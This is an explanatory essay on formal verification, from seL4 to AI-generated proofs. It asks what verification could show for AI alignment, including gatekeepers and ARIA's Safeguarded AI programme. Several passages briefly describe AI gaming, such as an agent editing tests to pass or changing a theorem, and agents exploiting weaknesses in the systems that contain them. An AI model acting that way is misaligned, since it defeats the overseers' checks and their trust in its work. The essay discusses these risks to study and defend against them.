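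| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months to design and write | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

In seL4, a reply capability lets a program answer a message. The kernel creates one when the message arrives and deletes it after a single use. Before the team added this feature, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on this. The feature made some of those invariants false, so the team had to change them and prove the new versions for the whole kernel. The feature took about 17% as much effort as the original proof.

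A simple new feature took only a few days, so the critics were wrong to think that a verifier would have to start again after every edit. But they were right that the work can be far out of proportion to the edit. One reason may be the square law, by which a feature that adds 10% to the definitions a theorem depends on should add about 21% to its proof.

Klein and colleagues noted, however, that proving code correct removes one of the most common reasons for changing it, which is to fix mistakes. The seL4 proofs have still grown, from about 500,000 lines in 2015 to about a million that Heiser's group was maintaining by 2019, while the kernel itself has grown only from 8,700 lines to about 12,000. Most of the added lines prove new properties or cover new processors, but someone has to keep them all working.

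### From fuzz tests to 180 million lines of proof

AI's ability to write proofs surprised specialists. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at Galois reports that Anthropic's Claude Code could finish many complex proof steps by itself, though it still needed a human "project manager".

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, published proofs on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The 15 researchers included Jason Gross, one of the proof engineers who had moved into AI safety.

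The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each has one or more small test programs, called entry points, which take a string of bytes and pass it to the library. The fuzzer supplies the strings and watches for crashes. The researchers turned these tests into theorems:

1. They compiled each entry point and its library into machine code for RISC-V processors, using musl, a small version of the standard C library.
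2. They automatically converted the test into a specification. It requires that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq that the machine code meets this specification, given a formal model of the processor and of Linux.
4. Rocq checked the proof.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote no-crash proofs for 239 entry points. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives their length as about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions. At the seL4 team's speed, people would need 18,000 person-years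 to write all 180 million lines. That figure overstates the labor saved, because people would have looked for shorter proofs, but no group of human experts could have done the job.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A proof has to cover every possible input under 64 MB, while a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

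The theorems are about machine code, so they hold even if the compiler has bugs, and the researchers did not need a verified compiler such as CompCert. They also needed only one formal model, of the processor and operating system, instead of one for each programming language.

### What the no-crash theorems leave out

The theorems cover a library only as its entry points use it, so a program that calls other functions, or calls the same functions differently, gets no guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the processor and the C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own warning that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, a different C library.

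Leip's security company, Zellic, has begun to close this gap with a partner, V12. They started in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October they had proved a security property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The x86 version is much harder. Before a simple C program reaches its own first line, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. The string comparison function takes 14 instructions in musl and 316 in the glibc version the team had to handle. Their theorem assumes one specific processor and a single-threaded program, and it allows the program to crash before reaching its own code.

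A bigger difference is that seL4's proof establishes functional correctness, while these theorems only rule out crashes. A library that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy the no-crash specification. Suppose a programmer adds checks for zero and overflow to the division fragment from the start of this account but swaps the two branches, so that x = 4 and y = 2 give 2 instead of 0. The program never crashes, so a no-crash proof would succeed, but a proof of functional correctness would fail.

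Even the original C fragment, with no checks, could be provably free of crashes on one machine and crash on another if the compiler produced an ordinary division instruction. When a RISC-V processor divides by zero, it returns −1 and continues. An x86 processor raises an error, which normally stops the program.

The seL4 theorem rules out crashes of this kind and also specifies what every system call must do. The team had to write a 4,900-line specification to state it. Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries partly because the specifications took them almost no work, since other people had already written the fuzz tests.

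AI can also prove functional correctness where a precise public standard exists. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote in assembly for six processor families. Lean proofs show that every algorithm computes what its specification says and that its running time does not depend on secret data. The developers can therefore make the code as intricate as they like for speed, contrary to the old belief that proof makes programs slow.

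### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., November 2026) covers one system in more depth, the messaging app Signal. It connects the security of Signal's protocol to the unmodified code of its reference library, as compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. The properties it proves include forward secrecy (an attacker who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation becomes private again after a theft, once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys).

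An AI agent writes the specifications under human guidance, and a team of other agents then searches for proofs without help. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if it establishes the specification that people approved, so the agents can't make their task easier by changing the theorem.

The proof is about 6.5 million lines long. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the looser figure of over three million. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library, as *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes. It also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification, though other projects can reuse the processor model.

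### Why the work moves to specifications

The seL4 team spent about four person-months writing the kernel's abstract specification, less than 2% of the effort it spent on the kernel and proof together. If the proof had taken no effort, the specification would have been about an eighth of the remaining work, and the effort of getting it right would have mattered much more.

That four-month figure leaves out the roughly 300 changes the team made to its abstract specification while trying to prove the design against it. People who spend years on a proof learn what their theorem means and where it falls short. When AI agents do the proof, nobody learns this along the way, so someone has to study the specification deliberately.

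Language models can also write specifications, but so far much less reliably than they write proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects examples from recent research. In one, researchers gave a model a deliberately false step, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable in Lean.

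In another test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the version of Raft in etcd, a widely used data store. Claude produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every automatic check but largely failed to describe etcd's version. Specifications written by the leading models scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code. A different agent wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. Lean could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original.

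Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that verification still needs experts. Their examples are still convincing, because anyone can check them. They recommend translating code into a formal model by fixed rules, since correcting one faulty rule corrects every translation that used it. When that is impractical, they suggest running the model and the real program on the same random inputs and comparing the results, much as Csmith's users compare compilers.

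Keles (2026) takes the criticism further in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. A person can easily check a bug report by running the program on the given input and seeing whether it fails. A theorem about all inputs is a much stronger claim, and a mistake in a definition, in the model of the machine or in the proof checker can undermine it. Proofs about machine code don't depend on the compiler or the programming language, but Keles thinks this solves only a small part of the problem, because they still depend on models of the processor and of Linux. He wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to name the properties they have proved. The no-crash theorems are a good reason to do so, since "formally verified" would put them on a par with seL4's.

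Keles is optimistic about verification in general, but has the most doubts about software close to its users. A database has a clean mathematical description, but a user interface depends on taste and convention, and he sees no single definition of a correct one. The critics of 1979 made much the same complaint about user interfaces, and making proofs easier to produce does not resolve it.

### Who changed minds about cost

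Large proofs were already taking less work before AI could help, as IronFleet and CertiKOS had shown. But specialists wrote both proofs, and Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs.

CompCert and seL4 may even have helped sustain the belief that proof takes too much work, because people quoted their figures to support it. In June 2025 Dafny cited the length of CompCert's proof to show why so little software gets verified. Kleppmann used seL4's 20 person-years for the same purpose that December, and predicted that AI would change the economics. Within a year, Keles was writing that AI had made formal verification mainstream. He reported that people had moved from asking how to prove something to asking what they could prove. These are only a few sources from within or near the field, but they all attribute the change to AI, and none attributes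 it to CompCert or seL4.

The older proofs now serve mainly as a standard of quality. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4's theorem as an example of what careful specification can achieve, and CompCert's as a model for proving a translation correct. Keles adds that the effort such proofs required used to give outsiders some reassurance. Researchers who spent years on a theorem were risking their reputations on it, so readers could assume that it was worth proving. Other experts then reviewed the work and built on it, and still found bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software about a thousandfold, far more than the same reviewers could examine.

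## What would an end-to-end demonstration in alignment have to show?

Even if AI could prove any true theorem about software, alignment researchers would still have to decide which theorem to prove. Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend, including in situations its developers never tried and on tasks too large for people to check. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make a failing set of tests pass. The agent could fix the program or edit the tests so that they check nothing. Both would satisfy the request as written, but the programmer wants only the first.

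Most work on alignment now concerns large language models, which are neural networks. Programmers write the software that runs such a network, but the network's behaviour depends mainly on billions of numbers called weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the network does well on a huge set of examples, so nobody chooses them individually.

People in alignment noticed the verification projects early. In 2013 and 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the problem, published interviews with verification researchers, including Gerwin Klein of seL4 and Kathleen Fisher of HACMS. The interviews show interest in verification, but they aren't evidence that either project changed what alignment researchers did.

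### The parts of a verification result

An end-to-end demonstration would have to connect a claim people care about, such as "this agent will not tamper with the tests", to the weights and software that actually run. The seL4 proof suggests what parts such a demonstration would need.

| Part | In the seL4 proof | In a proof about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What each system call may do | What the AI system may do, or what it may cause |
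| System | The kernel's C code, and later its binary | The weights, the software that runs them, and any tools the model can use |
| Model of the environment | The processor; user programs may do anything | Everything outside the system that matters to the claim, including people |
| Checker | Isabelle | A proof assistant, or a program that calculates bounds |
| Assumptions | Correct hardware, boot code and cache management | The same kinds, and that the model of the environment is accurate enough |

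The proof checker carries over to alignment most easily, since a proof assistant works the same way whatever the theorem is about. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes four levels (the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality) and treats the gap between each level and the next as a substantial difficulty. The seL4 refinement proof closes only the gap between specification and implementation, and all three gaps are wider for an AI system.

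An end-to-end demonstration in alignment would need a specification of good behaviour. The seL4 team could agree on what a kernel should do and write it down in 4,900 lines, but nobody has a comparable description for a general-purpose assistant. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a rule against false statements would not be enough. A rule against misleading people would need a precise definition of "misleading", and people disagree about that.

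Leroy could prove CompCert one pass at a time because he had designed it as a series of passes. The seL4 developers had a reason for every shortcut in the kernel, and they changed the design when a proof became too hard. Training produces a network's weights without such a design or a developer's reasons for them. Each layer of the network may contribute to many behaviours at once, and nobody has specified what any layer should do.

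The seL4 proof holds whatever user programs do because its theorem is only about the kernel. A proof that an AI system won't cause harm would also need a model of the system's environment. For example, a programmer might prove that no incoming message can crash an email program. But to prove that no message it sends will crash another email program, the programmer would need a model of every program that might receive one, including bugs nobody has found yet. People are harder to model than email programs because they react to what an AI system tells them, and some will deliberately misuse it.

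### Three theorems that would have to join up

Let f be the function that a model's weights define, from an input to an output. A complete argument could then have three steps:

1. The software and hardware compute f.
2. f has some property P for every input in a stated range.
3. In a stated model of the world, any system with property P keeps the chance of a specified harm below a limit.

Together, these three steps would imply that running the system keeps the chance of harm below the limit, provided that the model of the world is accurate enough. CLI's verified stack of 1989 joined theorems in a similar way. Researchers are working on each step separately, and nobody has joined all three for an AI model that people use.

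### Running the model correctly

Donaldson's Keystone project aims at the first theorem. Its researchers, at Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss technical university, are working on "inference serving" software, which receives users' requests, runs the model and returns its answers. Their funder, ARIA, asked for production-grade components with machine-checked proofs of their key properties, and expects AI to do much of the work.

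Donaldson argues that this software is now critical infrastructure. A bug might let an attacker shut down a service that governments and businesses rely on, or expose one customer's data to another whose requests share the same processor. The software also has an unusually clean specification for its size. Today's language models are transformers, networks that calculate the next token (a word or part of a word) as a definite mathematical function of the weights and the preceding tokens. Keystone's proof would show that fast, complicated code refines this function.

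The proof has to cover optimisations such as prefix caching. If two requests begin with the same 1,000 tokens of instructions, the server can process those tokens once and reuse the stored results for the second request. This is safe because, in these models, the intermediate results for a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the rest of the request can't change them. The proof would also need to establish the invariant that every stored result was computed from the tokens it is filed under. Otherwise, the server might confuse two different beginnings and give one customer an answer based on another's text.

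The specification is less clean for arithmetic. The order of additions makes no difference for real numbers, but it can change the result in floating-point arithmetic. In 64-bit floating point, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. Fast software may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing together. The specification therefore has to fix an order or allow a small error, and a small error can occasionally change which token the model produces. Keystone has only just begun and has no results yet showing how its researchers will handle this.

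In June 2026 RAND, an American research institute, published an expert survey on whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure" the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). Two months later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed purpose-built facilities to protect AI models from the most capable state attackers. These would combine strict partitioning, one-way data devices and formal methods to ensure confidentiality and integrity, the same two security properties that the seL4 team proved. RAND thinks such centres could be built today with proven technology.

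*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because AI agents might themselves try to exploit weaknesses in the systems around them. It concedes that verification can't eliminate every risk, but argues that securing even the parts people can define formally would leave agents fewer weaknesses to exploit.

Complete success on this target would prove nothing about whether the model behaves well. If the weights define a model that gives dangerous advice, verified software will deliver that advice, much as CompCert correctly compiles a badly designed program. The work still matters to alignment because people have to rely on this software to monitor and contain models they don't fully trust.

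### Proving something about a small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues worked on the second theorem. Mechanistic interpretability means working out a network's method from its weights. The researchers trained very small transformers to report the largest number in a list, then proved lower bounds on how often the transformers were right.

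With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. A computer can run the network on all of them, which proves its exact accuracy. With 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ lists, too many to try. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network works.

These networks learn to pay most attention to the largest number and then copy it to the output. A simplified version with invented figures shows how a proof can use this. Suppose the network divides its attention among the four numbers in proportion to eˣ, where x is the number, and let a be the share that goes to the largest. Attention to the largest number raises the right answer's score, compared with any wrong answer, by 10 points times that share. Attention to other numbers lowers it by at most 20 points times theirs. The right answer's lead is therefore at least

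10a − 20(1 − a) = 30a − 20,

which is positive whenever a is more than 2/3. The proof now needs only three cases:

- The largest number appears once, and the others are all at least 2 smaller. Then a is at least 1/(1 + 3e⁻²), or about 0.71, so the network is right.
- The largest number appears more than once. Then a is at least 2/(2 + 2e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the network is right.
- The largest number appears once, and the next largest is exactly 1 smaller. Then a could be as low as 1/(1 + 3e⁻¹), or about 0.48, so the proof fails and has to count every such list as an error.

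The third case contains 4 × 63³ = 1,000,188 lists, about 6% of the total. This proves, without running the network, that it is right on at least 94% of lists. The true figure may be higher. For the list 50, 49, 7, 3, the share a is about 0.73, so the network gets it right although the proof counts it as wrong. Splitting the third case into smaller ones would improve the bound but make the proof longer.

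Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing proofs for their real networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave better bounds. The main obstacle was noise in the weights, meaning small irregularities with no pattern. These usually cancel out when the network runs, but a short proof has to assume the worst about each of them, and the worst cases compound.

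*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi, Gross and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to networks that had learned a harder task, combining two rearrangements of five objects. The proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. The saving is modest, the problem has only 14,400 possible inputs, and the networks are tiny compared with any language model.

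Larger proofs of this kind would still leave two problems unsolved. First, nobody can yet write down the property P that a well-behaved assistant should have, whereas "report the largest number" is a complete specification. Second, these proofs only guarantee average accuracy. An accuracy of 94% is useful if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker would look for inputs in the other 6%.

### Guaranteeing effects in the world

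The third theorem is the goal of Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides evidence, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

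For a very simple case, imagine an AI system that controls the heater in a tank of liquid:

- **World model:** in each minute, the heater raises the temperature by 1 to 3 degrees if it is on. If it is off, the temperature stays the same or falls.
- **Safety specification:** the temperature never goes above 90 degrees.
- **Rule:** a small program between the AI and the heater blocks the command "on" whenever the temperature is above 87.

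The proof is by induction. Suppose the temperature is at most 90 now. If the heater is off for the next minute, the temperature will still be at most 90. If the heater is on, the temperature is at most 87 now, so it can reach at most 90. A tank that starts at or below 90 therefore never exceeds it.

This proof doesn't depend on how the AI makes its choices, so it works even for a huge network that nobody understands. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, relies on this. In a comment endorsing co-author Nora Ammann's response to critics, he agreed that directly proving properties of large transformers is unlikely to be practical. He would instead put a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI must supply a proof that each proposed action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. CompCert treats its register allocator the same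 way. The second theorem is unnecessary for any property a gatekeeper can enforce.

The guarantee still depends on the world model. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees low, the program may switch the heater on when the true temperature is 89, and the tank may reach 92.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson criticised both this framework and an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro, *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). The earlier paper made the very strong claim that anyone who wants an AI that never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably meet those requirements.

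Dickson's most basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

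Omohundro answered that engineers already manage this gap. The world has about five million bridges, and they rarely fail, because engineers follow well-tested design rules. People could write those rules in Lean and have a checker confirm that each new design obeys them. Another participant replied that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably find a design that obeyed every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro agreed that current practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and said proofs would have to cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. But people have to describe that class first, and the proof gives no protection against an attack they left out.

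In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of part of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Their proof is a partial counterexample to Dickson's claim that no engineered system has a guarantee about its physical behaviour. It assumes that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults, so the guarantee is about a simplified world, as Dickson would expect, but it is still useful.

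Two more objections concern complexity and data. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers also could not supply the starting data, since mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes.

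Omohundro replied that he had never proposed such a simulation. A biosafety board would decide which DNA sequences are safe, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine refuses to make any others. He added that a proof about the future need not simulate it. Conservation of energy limits how far a weight on a spring can ever swing, just as the heater proof covers every future minute. This is a good answer for a machine with a list of approved sequences. It does not show how to achieve the broader goal, which Dickson quotes from Dalrymple and colleagues, of keeping the "risk of harmful applications" below a proven bound, because the board would have to judge that risk without a proof.

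The two also disagreed about whether AI would help in time. Dickson expected it to help with proofs, but thought major help with modelling and specification would come only with superintelligence, which would be too late. Omohundro reported predictions that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and hoped it would also translate engineering knowledge into formal models. The proofs that Anthropic published in October 2026 support the optimism about proving. AI remains weaker at specification, as shown by the mistranslated statements that Tolmach and Klaus collected.

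Dickson's last objection is that people can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Someone may have altered the machine, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't see which model is answering. Dickson concludes that any guarantee would require intensive and continuous inspection. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, so that an altered machine stops working. That would reduce the need for inspection, but people would still have to trust the manufacturer and the tamper detection. Users of seL4 have a milder version of this problem, since they must check that the proof covers their exact processor and settings.

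Another defender of the framework objected that Dickson had misread it as promising a failure rate of zero, when a specification can instead limit the probability of harm. Dickson replied that where one failure could be catastrophic, only a limit very close to zero would be worth having. Very small limits have a further problem. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most ε if the world model is adequate, and let δ be the chance that it is not. Then all anyone can conclude is that

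chance of harm ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a thousand, the overall limit is about one in a thousand. A better proof would barely lower that limit, because it can reduce only ε. Reducing δ requires better knowledge of the world.

### What a gatekeeper could and could not demonstrate

Most of Omohundro's replies defend a narrower claim than the one Dickson attacked. They concern what a machine will refuse to do, with people deciding what it should refuse. An end-to-end demonstration of this claim looks feasible. A team could let a capable AI system control something useful, such as a laboratory instrument, through a gatekeeper with a short specification. The team would prove the gatekeeper correct down to its binary code and run it on a verified kernel so that the AI could not bypass it. It would also publish its assumptions about the hardware and the instrument, and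 invite a red team to attack the result.

Such a demonstration would show that people can safely use an AI system they don't trust, within limits they have chosen. It would not show that the system is aligned, because the theorem would hold even if the system proposed a forbidden action at every step.

The gatekeeper approach suits machines with few actions and clear rules about which to allow. A general-purpose assistant acts mainly by writing text and code for people. Nobody could list all the safe sentences, and the same sentence may help one reader and mislead another. A gatekeeper would therefore need a specification of good behaviour, which nobody has been able to write.

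## Would one ambitious demonstration help alignment more than incremental results?

Building a gatekeeper, proving it correct and inviting experts to attack it would probably take a team years, and the same money could pay for many smaller studies. The British research agency ARIA faced this choice in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In 2024 it planned to work toward one large demonstration, but by 2026 it had replaced that plan with a series of shorter projects.

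A large demonstration seems worth attempting where people can agree beforehand on what would count as success, which for now mostly means security software and the containment of AI systems. Smaller tests are probably more useful for learning whether a model itself behaves well.

### Why a large project might be worth it

The best argument for a flagship project, a large project meant to show that a method works on a realistic system, is that it can refute a claim of impossibility. De Millo and colleagues already accepted in 1979 that people could verify small algorithms, so verifying more of them would not have changed their minds. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for ARIA's programme, picked out three claims to challenge:

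- Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world.
- Even with such a specification, it would not pay to train an AI system that provably meets it.
- Even if such systems existed, hardly anyone would use them.

No paper about a toy problem could refute the third claim. Dalrymple wanted an organisation to run such a system in its everyday operations.

A large project also forces researchers to make separate methods fit together. Suppose one team proves that the software running a model computes each score to within 0.01 of its exact value, and another proves that the exact scores always favour an allowed action over a forbidden one. Both results are worth publishing, but together they don't prove that the system is safe. If the two exact scores differ by only 0.005, rounding could reverse their order. The second team needs to prove a lead of more than 0.02,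 because one score could come out 0.01 too low and the other 0.01 too high. A team that had to combine the theorems would notice this gap, which two teams working separately might miss.

Large projects train people too, as seL4 did, and they give later funders a precedent. seL4 has since become a precedent in AI safety. When ARIA was still deciding what to fund, *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (Dalrymple, 2023) listed an introduction to seL4 among its 57 sources. ARIA now cites HACMS, which seL4 and CompCert had helped to justify, as evidence that its own plans can work. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive, so the precedent's influence there partly reflects her own conviction, although she arrived after the programme had begun.

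These benefits are not automatic, since CLI's and Verisoft's demonstrations changed few minds outside verification.

Some research may be too big for small grants. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety research by importance, and by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on expected progress, including understanding how models reason internally and securing the systems that models run on. O'Brien and colleagues think these probably need larger programmes lasting several years. However, six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests of dangerous abilities, which is incremental work. Each of the top five areas had only three to nine ratings, so the ranking is weak evidence either way.

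### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone thinks a safety method has a 10% chance of scaling, meaning it would work on the AI systems people actually use. The numbers in this example are invented.

A flagship project using the method would succeed 80% of the time if the method scales and 10% of the time if it does not. Because success is eight times likelier if the method scales, someone who starts with odds of 1 to 9 that it scales should use Bayes' rule to multiply those odds by eight if the project succeeds. The new odds are 8 to 9, a probability of 8/17, or about 47%.

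The same money could instead pay for ten small studies. Many methods work on small problems, so each study would succeed 80% of the time even if the method does not scale, and 96% of the time if it does. One success is therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the method scales. But if the studies are independent and all ten succeed, the combined ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. The odds that the method scales become 6.2 to 9, a probability of about 41%.

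| Result | Combined ratio | Chance that the method scales |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship succeeds | 8 | 47% |
| Flagship fails | 0.22 | 2% |
| Ten independent small studies succeed | 6.2 | 41% |
| Nine succeed and one fails | 1.03 | 10% |
| Ten succeed, all in the same toy setting | 1.2 | 12% |

Ten modest results can be nearly as persuasive as one spectacular result. They are also about as likely, since the ambitious demonstration has a 17% chance of success and the ten small studies have a 16% chance of all succeeding.

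The last row shows what can go wrong with small studies. If all ten use the same kind of tiny network, and it happens to suit the method, it will do so in every study. The table takes the extreme case, in which the first success guarantees the other nine, so the ten results provide only as much evidence as one. Real studies would fall between 12% and 41%, depending on how much they have in common.

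With these numbers, one failed study cancels almost all of the increase from nine successes. If nobody published the failure, a reader who saw only the nine successes would put the chance at 36% when it should be 10%.

The flagship project is much more likely to fail than to succeed, and failure would cut the chance that the method scales from 10% to about 2%. That drop would be too large if the project was so difficult that even a good method would usually fail. Suppose the project would succeed 40% of the time if the method scales and 5% of the time if it does not. Success is still eight times as likely if the method scales, but failure now lowers the chance that it scales only to about 7%. Funders may not make this distinction, and could abandon a promising method because one team ran out of time.

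### ARIA's plan in 2024

Dalrymple's plan started from his complaint that existing safety tests give little assurance about untested inputs. He wanted a guarantee that for every situation in a stated, possibly infinite, range, the chance of unsafe behaviour is below a chosen limit. The Guaranteed Safe AI framework has this aim. His example specification requires less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. Checking this would require a mathematical model that can predict what would have happened without the controller.

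By the end, Dalrymple hoped for a working demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. The AI system had to beat existing methods on performance and robustness, in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He preferred fields with established methods so that people could compare the results. Leroy had compared CompCert with GCC for much the same reason.

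The demonstration also had a political purpose, unlike seL4's. Dalrymple wrote that success would "produce a scientific consensus" that AI with numerical safety guarantees was a practical goal. He also described a simplified model of competition in which AI developers could all have reason to use very powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees, provided the restriction lasted less than 15 years and they still earned more than 5% of what they would from unrestricted AI.

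ARIA made a single large bet on the machine-learning part of the research. Its call for applications offered one organisation £18 million to run all of it.

### How the plan changed

ARIA never awarded the £18 million grant. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon be able to do much of the work the grant was meant to fund.

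Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went to open-source tools that help large numbers of AI agents write proofs and help people check what was proved. She also judged that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to form in time, and decided to focus on making society more resilient.

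ARIA dropped the next round of demonstrations on physical systems too. The agency explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA says rapid progress has since ruled out. Even a perfect demonstration would have come after people had the less restricted product.

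The first applications are now in cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that verified components, including seL4, can withstand determined attackers on real vehicles. She adds that proofs have historically become much harder as systems grow, but she expects AI to change this. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, makes the same point by quoting the person-years spent on seL4 and CompCert. The two projects are therefore both an encouragement and a warning about the effort required.

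ARIA plans to fund three to six teams to build verified security software, and an independent red team to attack it. They will work in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, each team builds a component and proves its key security properties, while the red team can watch.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break it.
3. In the last week, the team studies the red team's report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

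Projects last 10 to 15 months, so each team could complete five to eight cycles. In terms of the invented example, ARIA has replaced one large bet with several medium-sized ones. The teams are meant to build software that people could use, which avoids the problem of a shared toy setting. But they share a red team, so anything it tends to overlook could affect every result. ARIA had not yet named the teams on the latest version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, although Donaldson's Keystone project already has ARIA funding.

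ARIA's history is good evidence that a long AI project can go out of date. The original plan appeared in February 2024, and its central machine-learning grant was gone 21 months later. The seL4 proof took about five years, but the processors it was written for were still in use when it was finished. ARIA's history is not evidence that a flagship alignment demonstration would fail, because the agency changed course before anyone had attempted the demonstration.

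Ammann still wants working systems to change what experts believe is achievable and therefore what they attempt, as CompCert and seL4 did at DARPA. She calls this "discursive impact", and it is one of three kinds of impact she wants. But the subject of the demonstrations has changed. Dalrymple's leading idea in the 2025 interview was a verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations. It would protect people from attackers who use AI, but would not test whether any AI system behaves as people intend.

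### When nobody can judge success

ARIA argues that cybersecurity suits proof because attacks sent over a network can only exploit what the code does, which people can in principle describe completely. But it warns that a specification may be incomplete, a team may overlook a route of attack, and assumptions may fail in use, so it is paying for a red team.

In alignment, the lack of an agreed specification would also make a success less informative. The invented flagship had a 10% chance of succeeding if its method does not scale. If the team can redefine success midway, perhaps by choosing a property that turns out to be easy to prove, that chance might rise to 40%. A success would then be only twice as likely if the method scales as if it does not. It should raise the probability that the method scales from 10% to about 18%, not 47%, though the announcement might look just as impressive.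 A team could guard against this by publishing its definition of success before it starts, preferably after sceptics have agreed to it.

CSIRO's decision to disband the seL4 group showed how an impressive result can make a problem look solved. In alignment, such a result could also lead people to trust a system beyond what the theorem covers. A company might advertise an assistant as "provably safe" when it had verified only the software that runs it. Customers might then let the assistant send payments or change medical records without supervision. An incremental result is less likely to be misused this way because few people outside the field hear about it.

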